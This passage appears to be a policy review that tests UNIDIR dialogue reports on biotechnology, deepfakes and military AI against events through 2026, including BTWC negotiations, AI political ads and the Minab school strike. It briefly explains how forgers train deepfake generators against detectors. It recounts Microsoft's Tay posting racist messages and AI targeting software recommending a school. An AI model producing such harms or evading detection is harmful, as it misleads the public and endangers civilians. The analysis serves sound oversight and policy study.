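Gene editing means changing an organism's DNA at a chosen place, and a tool called CRISPR has made this faster, cheaper and more precise. CRISPR may help treat cancer and genetic defects, and researchers had already used it to develop a 20-minute test for COVID-19. But it could also help someone modify known disease agents, recreate old ones or create new ones. Anand notes that many applications were still at an early stage. The panels were supposed to consider how realistic the risk of misuse was, but her report doesn't estimate how likely misuse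 was or when it might occur.

The second panel discussed community laboratories, where people practise biology outside universities and companies. The first such laboratory opened in the United States in 2010, and there were more than 100 worldwide by 2020. They let more people take part in research, and some start-ups began in them. In 2011 American and European community laboratories wrote a code of conduct on safety and security. Community laboratories are easy to find, but people who work alone in a garage may have no contact with the movement or its code.

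The same panel covered cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. They make research cheaper and easier to repeat, but they could be vulnerable to cyberattack, and customers have more privacy than in a traditional laboratory. Anand writes that operators may not know which experiments a customer is running, but also that companies were still few and small enough to check customers and their experiments by hand. These claims are inconsistent unless they describe different companies, and she does not say how common each practice was.

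Nanobiotechnology uses materials engineered at the scale of a billionth of a metre to study or influence living things. Doctors already use such materials to deliver cancer drugs to cells. Speakers worried that similar methods could deliver harmful agents, although Anand says the technology improves existing weapons rather than creating new ones. The technology could also produce better sensors for detecting chemical and biological weapons. Anand also says that many states were investing heavily in military uses, but her evidence is a set of slides from a participating consultancy, so the claim needs independent support.

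### Lists of organisms and parts of organisms

Many governments use export controls to keep biological weapons from spreading. They list dangerous pathogens, toxins and equipment, and exporters need permission to send these abroad. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, keeps a common list.

These lists mostly name whole organisms, but the new tools work with parts of organisms, such as a gene with a particular function. Listed and unlisted organisms may share such a part. Some lists cover parts, but mostly those found only in listed pathogens. Anand found it unclear whether the controls apply when a part from an unlisted organism has the same function as a controlled one. The companies that supply genetic material often have to decide for themselves whether an order is dangerous.

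The lists also concentrate on disease. In 2018, students in iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, learned that a microbe they were working on could degrade electronics. A list of human, animal and plant diseases would not cover that kind of harm.

This gap in the controls does not necessarily mean there is a gap in the ban on biological weapons. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) applies to both natural and artificial agents and forbids their use for hostile purposes. Experts disagreed only about whether it covers some entirely synthetic constructs that differ from any natural DNA or RNA. However, customs officers need to know which items require a licence, and they cannot determine that from a ban on hostile purposes.

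Parts could be controlled by what they do, but that is harder to check than an organism's name because a gene's function may depend on where it is and what surrounds it. Legitimate laboratories also use many of the same functions, so a broad rule could burden medical research. Anand calls for controls that can deal with functionally equivalent parts but does not say how broad they should be.

### The remedies and their obstacles

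The panels preferred to adapt existing agreements, because states could not negotiate a new treaty for every invention. Their main proposal was a collective scientific review for the BTWC. Each member state was responsible for following developments on its own, and Anand argued that a joint review would give them a common technical basis for policy. It could also bring outside experts into the discussion.

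A voluntary code of conduct could support the treaty, as the Hague Ethical Guidelines do in chemistry. Providers could check their customers and restrict access to dangerous materials. Education could start early, as it does in iGEM, where students learn about safety and security while they design organisms. Speakers wanted training to suit local conditions, for example by working through national academies in southeast Asia.

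Each remedy had its own difficulty. A single code would not suit laboratories with very different facilities, and people outside the movement might never see it. As cloud laboratories grew, their staff would find it harder to check every customer, and customers in different countries might be under different rules. Many states, particularly in the Global South, still lacked comprehensive biosecurity rules. The panels also cited distrust between innovators and biosecurity specialists, and states' reluctance to share control of disarmament, as obstacles.

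Anand also says that the BTWC could benefit from verification and on-site inspections like those for chemical weapons. This is by far the most ambitious of the proposals, but she gives it a single sentence. In the 1990s, states began negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001.

### The BTWC talks since 2020

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it and proposed a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The group has to agree on the details by consensus. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the daily reports by independent observer Richard Guthrie on the treaty's meetings.

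The proposed mechanism combines a body open to all members with a smaller reporting committee (UNIDIR, 2026). It would provide the collective review that the 2020 panels wanted. The experts would act in a personal capacity, but states would nominate them.

In August, negotiators agreed on text about the topics for review and the composition of the reporting committee. They also made progress on the reporting schedule, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organization that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. By the end of that session, 93.5 per cent of the working group's whole draft report had formal or informal agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

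Success may be further off than that figure suggests. All the agreement is provisional, and states can abandon it if they do not accept the whole text. The remaining disputes include how far the new bodies must decide by consensus and how freely states should share biological materials and technology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding". Even if the group agrees, the mechanism has to go to the treaty's review conference in 2027.

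The other remedies have had mixed results. A code of conduct now exists, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. *2023 Biorisks, Biosecurity and Biological Disarmament Conference Report*, by Feakes, Garzon Maceda and colleagues, records that the guidelines were on the programme of a conference that UNIDIR held with UNODA and the World Health Organization in July 2023. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the guidelines from the working group's draft, Iran wanted only to "take note" of them, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". On verification, the draft mainly lists possible topics for future discussion.

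Customer screening has advanced outside the treaty. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, has developed an open-source tool that helps DNA suppliers check orders against risky sequences, and has mapped more than fifty regulatory frameworks, according to UNIDIR. Meanwhile, the problem with lists of organisms has become more pressing. At the opening of the August talks, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, which no list could have named in advance.

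## Deepfakes and artificial intelligence: the 2021 and 2022 editions

The 2021 edition covered one use of AI, making convincing fakes, while the 2022 edition covered AI more broadly, especially its use in war. Speakers at both made judgements that can now be checked against later events.

### How deepfakes differ from older fakes

People were doctoring photographs long before computers, but it took skill and time. Anand and Bianco give four reasons why deepfakes are different, drawing on the keynote by Nina Schick of the consultancy Tamang Ventures:

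- AI can imitate a face or voice so closely that people may soon be unable to tell the copy from the original.
- It can invent people and events as well as alter existing recordings.
- It works on video, audio and text, not just still images.
- Simple apps are making it available to everyone.

The last point was the weakest in 2021, because the simple apps could do little and the best fakes still took the resources of a state or a well-funded group. Crude editing could also do harm. In one viral video, someone made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk just by slowing the footage down.

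The most common kind of deepfake is the face swap. A program called an encoder learns to reduce pictures of two people, A and B, to their pose, expression and lighting, leaving out their identities. A separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from the reduced version. To make the fake, the user runs a picture of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression.

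A generative adversarial network can create faces of people who do not exist. It uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other.

The speakers also worried about fake text. Georgetown University researchers had tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, on six disinformation tasks and found it better at slanted than neutral writing. At the time, only vetted researchers and developers could use GPT-3, but OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public 15 months after the meeting.

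### The liar's dividend and other risks

Once the public knows that convincing deepfakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can also claim that it is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Anand and Bianco's main example is the claim that the video of George Floyd's death was a deepfake. Few people believed it, so the example doesn't show that the tactic works.

The paper also cites research suggesting that people who engage with deepfakes on social media become sceptical of all kinds of information. This complicates its first recommendation, to raise public awareness of deepfakes, because warnings about fakes may also make real evidence easier to dismiss.

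The speakers discussed several security risks. Deepfakes could make influence operations cheaper and more persuasive, and in 2021 the FBI warned that hostile groups would "almost certainly" use synthetic content within 12 to 18 months. Criminals could also use deepfakes for fraud. In 2019 someone allegedly used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer more than €200,000.

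In a military crisis, a fake report that one nuclear-armed state had put its forces on high alert could lead others to do the same. The danger is that a deepfake might appear when leaders are already tense and have little time to check it. Anand and Bianco do not claim that a deepfake alone would start a nuclear war.

Analysts increasingly use commercial satellite images to check whether states keep their agreements, so faked images could undermine arms control. A government could use a fake image to accuse a rival of building a forbidden missile site, or dismiss a genuine image of its own forbidden site as fake. States with their own satellites can compare pictures, so the damage would probably be greatest for smaller states, journalists and independent researchers.

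The large-scale harms discussed in 2021 were mostly scenarios, with few public examples. Most known victims were individuals, especially women whose faces had been put into pornography without their consent. Speakers expected deepfakes to follow the path of cyberattacks, which first targeted individuals and later whole countries.

### Detecting a fake and signing an original

Deepfake detectors examine the suspect file for signs of forgery. Early methods looked for specific errors, such as odd blinking, while newer ones train a neural network to tell real examples from fake ones. Most methods for still images fail on video because compression damages the data they need. Video detectors therefore compare successive frames or look for flaws within one frame, such as a visible edge around a swapped face. Other tools look for mistakes in content, such as mismatched earrings, or compare a politician's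 speech and head movements with genuine recordings. Text detectors look for unusually predictable wording. Human editors can remove other signs of machine writing before publication.

Forgers can also use each of these clues to learn what to fix. A forger with access to a detector can keep altering a file until it passes, or train a generator against the detector. Anand and Bianco conclude that there may never be a guaranteed way to detect deepfakes.

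Media provenance starts with the original file instead. In 2021 the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects involving the BBC, Microsoft, Adobe and the New York Times, was designing a system that works like this:

1. A camera or editing program records who made the file, when, and how they edited it.
2. The software calculates a hash of the file, the same kind of short code that links the blocks of a distributed ledger.
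3. The publisher signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key, then embeds them in the file or stores them elsewhere.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature, which reveals any later change to the file.

A provenance system does not look for flaws in a file, so better fakes do not defeat it. But editing a file can remove its provenance record, and a file without one may be either a forgery or a genuine video from a witness who wants to stay anonymous. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. Provenance is most useful to news organizations and governments that want people to be able to verify their material. Investigators still need detection for anonymous clips.

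The speakers who explained these methods had a stake in them. Giorgio Patrini co-founded Sensity, which sells detection tools, and Laura Ellis worked for the BBC. Sensity was also the source of the statement that the number of deepfake videos found online had doubled every six months since 2018.

C2PA published its first technical standard in 2022, and Google built it into the Pixel 10's camera in 2025. This makes signing easier, but signing helps viewers only if websites keep and display the record.

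### Rules for deepfakes

By 2021 some governments had banned certain uses of deepfakes. South Korea made it a crime to produce or distribute deepfake pornography without consent, and California banned deepfakes of political candidates within 60 days of an election. Such laws have to leave room for free speech, and they are hard to enforce against someone in another country or on a little-known website.

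Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission, thought the EU's proposed AI law could have effects beyond Europe, because companies that had to label synthetic media in the EU might choose to do so everywhere. The EU adopted the law in 2024. It requires AI providers to mark generated media in a form that software can read, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with looser rules for art and satire. The law originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, so it is too early to judge Heikkilä's prediction.

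Under their own policies, most social media companies labelled synthetic media and removed it only if it was deceptive and likely to cause harm. Anand and Bianco note that users may ignore labels, and that moderators could miss a faked satellite image because it looks harmless. Voluntary policies also depend on who owns the company. Yoel Roth, who spoke for Twitter in 2021, left the company in November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought it.

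Anand and Bianco found no coordinated international effort on deepfakes, and argued that states would first have to set up international structures for governing AI in general. That condition seems too strict, since South Korea and California had not waited for a general AI law. Meeting it could also take a long time. In November 2026 a UN committee voted by only 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU had objected.

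### Deepfakes in the 2026 US elections

The 2026 US midterm elections provide the best evidence so far of how political campaigns use synthetic media. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism institute Poynter). About 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

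The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, finds AI-made political ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, and calls its total an undercount (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By 11 October the group had found 220 videos and $137 million in spending (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). More than 70 per cent of the videos did not disclose their use of AI. Ridout and Franz blame a patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure (*We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, 2026).

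These figures cover more than deepfakes, because some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage. They measure what campaigns paid to show the ads, not whether viewers believed them. But they support the 2021 forecast that synthetic media would become widely accessible.

The 2021 speakers had focused more on covert deception than on candidates' open use of deepfakes. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue. A provenance record would only have confirmed that the ad came from Paxton's campaign. Detection could have shown that the scene was artificial, but Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence even voters who recognize an ad as AI. Ridout also feared that some voters would stop believing anything.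 That would help liars in the way the 2021 speakers predicted, but it is not a measured effect.

Anand and Bianco also reported an estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of online video would be synthetic by the end of the decade. They attributed it to "experts" but cited only Schick's keynote. Counts of American political ads cover too little of online video to test the estimate. It is also too vague to confirm or reject without a definition of "synthetic", which could mean only fully generated video or also include real footage edited with AI.

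### What AI is and how it goes wrong

The 2022 edition began with Julia Stoyanovich of New York University explaining the basics of AI by comparing it to baking bread, as Anand and He recount. A rules-based program is like a complete recipe, which gives roughly the same loaf every time. In machine learning, the baker tries different ingredients and oven times, tastes each loaf and keeps what works. The data include the ingredients, the oven settings, measurements of the loaf and people's opinions of its taste.

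People still have to decide what makes a good loaf, how many attempts are enough, and whether a system that has learned to make one type of bread can be trusted with another. The comparison shows how many human decisions go into a system that seems automatic. It is less useful for large language models, which handle so many tasks that their makers cannot check every kind of answer in advance.

Anand and He describe three kinds of bias. One of them, pre-existing bias, comes from the data. A self-driving car may fail to recognize a pedestrian in a wheelchair if its training pictures did not show any wheelchair users. Even accurate data can carry over unfairness that already exists in society.

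Technical bias comes from the system's design, including the choice of what it should do well. Suppose a system has to sort 10,000 people, 500 of them combatants, and is right 95 per cent of the time about both combatants and civilians. It will flag 475 combatants, but also 475 of the 9,500 civilians, so half the people it flags will be civilians. Designers can make the system more cautious about flagging people, but then it will miss more combatants, so somebody has to decide which error matters more.

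Emergent bias develops as a system is used. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter and began posting racist messages in less than a day. Users can also trust a system too much and ignore evidence that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Others trust it too little and ignore good advice.

### AI in war and peacebuilding

Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University told the 2022 meeting that militaries wanted AI to provide faster decisions, better coordination, greater precision, and machines that can survive where people cannot. Existing uses were "rudimentary and not at scale", and most involved gathering and analysing intelligence. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that armed forces typically take 10 to 15 years to buy and fully deploy a new technology.

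Anand and He wrote that AI was becoming good at narrow, repeatable tasks with clear criteria for success. But it still failed easily in changing or cluttered surroundings, and an enemy could fool it. Faster decisions could also escalate a conflict by accident. The risk was greatest with nuclear weapons, and experts generally agreed that people should make the critical decisions. Even an AI system that worked well could be dangerous if it helped one state find another's nuclear forces, because the second state might then fear a first strike.

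The UN was also using AI in peacebuilding. Its political department worked with the company Remesh on online discussions in local dialects for up to 1,000 anonymous participants. People answered questions in their own words and rated each other's answers. Within minutes, the software identified the most popular proposals and showed how support varied between groups. In 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen used it to consult more than 500 Yemenis, a third of them women.

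This is a quick way to hear from people whom mediators might never meet, but it leaves out anyone without a phone, electricity or an internet connection. Some people may also see analyzing online conversations in a war zone as surveillance. Remesh's founder and a UN official who worked on such projects sat on the panel. Anand and He give no evidence that the consultations changed the course of a peace process.

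### Turning principles into practice

Responsible AI begins with broad principles such as fairness, safety and accountability. An organization then has to decide what each principle requires of a particular system, who will check it, and when. In the wheelchair example, fairness might mean collecting pictures of wheelchair users during design, measuring the error rate for them before release, recording the results, and continuing to check once the car is on the road. Principles can also conflict. For example, the most accurate system may be the hardest to understand.

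The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, then published a plan with more than 60 tasks and named an organization responsible for each. Sony made an ethics assessment a compulsory part of quality control for its electronics products. Microsoft engineers must report systems that could threaten human rights or cause injury, and a specialist team then works with them on safeguards. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and in 2022 the organization was developing a tool to help governments assess a system's effects.

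Anand and He write that such tools can "proactively ensure" that decisions lead to the intended outcomes. This claim is too strong, because checks can reveal a problem but someone must have the authority and time to act on it. Like Microsoft, the Pentagon and Sony were describing their own procedures.

### The Iran war as a test

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled intelligence and command software, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Military AI is no longer small in scale, but that does not make Konaev's judgement wrong for 2022. The war began nine years after the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, slightly less than Hagström's 10 to 15 years.

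On the first day, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

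The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), it reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts in staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed to the strike. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but quotes retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision. It is still unclear how much the software contributed.

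If these accounts are right, the failure was simpler than the brittleness speakers described in 2022. Even a very capable system can recommend the wrong target if its information is out of date. Human approval, the main safeguard proposed in 2022, does little good if the person sees the same outdated record and has no time to question it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, said that such deaths often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI could speed up this kind of error.

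The case also shows the limits of Responsible AI. The Pentagon's plan was one of the most detailed in 2022, but a plan cannot make up for missing staff. Lewis added that militaries do not get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

Outside war, the 2022 description of AI as good mainly at narrow tasks is out of date. General-purpose models now write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems. Self-driving cars, Anand and He's main example of brittleness, carry paying passengers in several American cities. But people can check software and proofs, as they could check the results of the narrow tasks of 2022. No comparable test can confirm before a strike that a building is still a military site.

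### UN talks on military AI

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported the UN General Assembly's latest resolution on these weapons.

Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". But in November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons committed only to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left it unclear whether the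 rules would be binding, according to CNA's article of the same title (2026).

Such rules might not cover software like Maven, because a person who approves each target, at least formally, decides to attack. Speakers in 2022 had already called for attention to AI that supports military decisions, and the next edition included a discussion of how states should organize future talks, according to UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2023* (2023). In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military uses of AI, particularly those other than autonomous weapons, but did not start negotiations on them.
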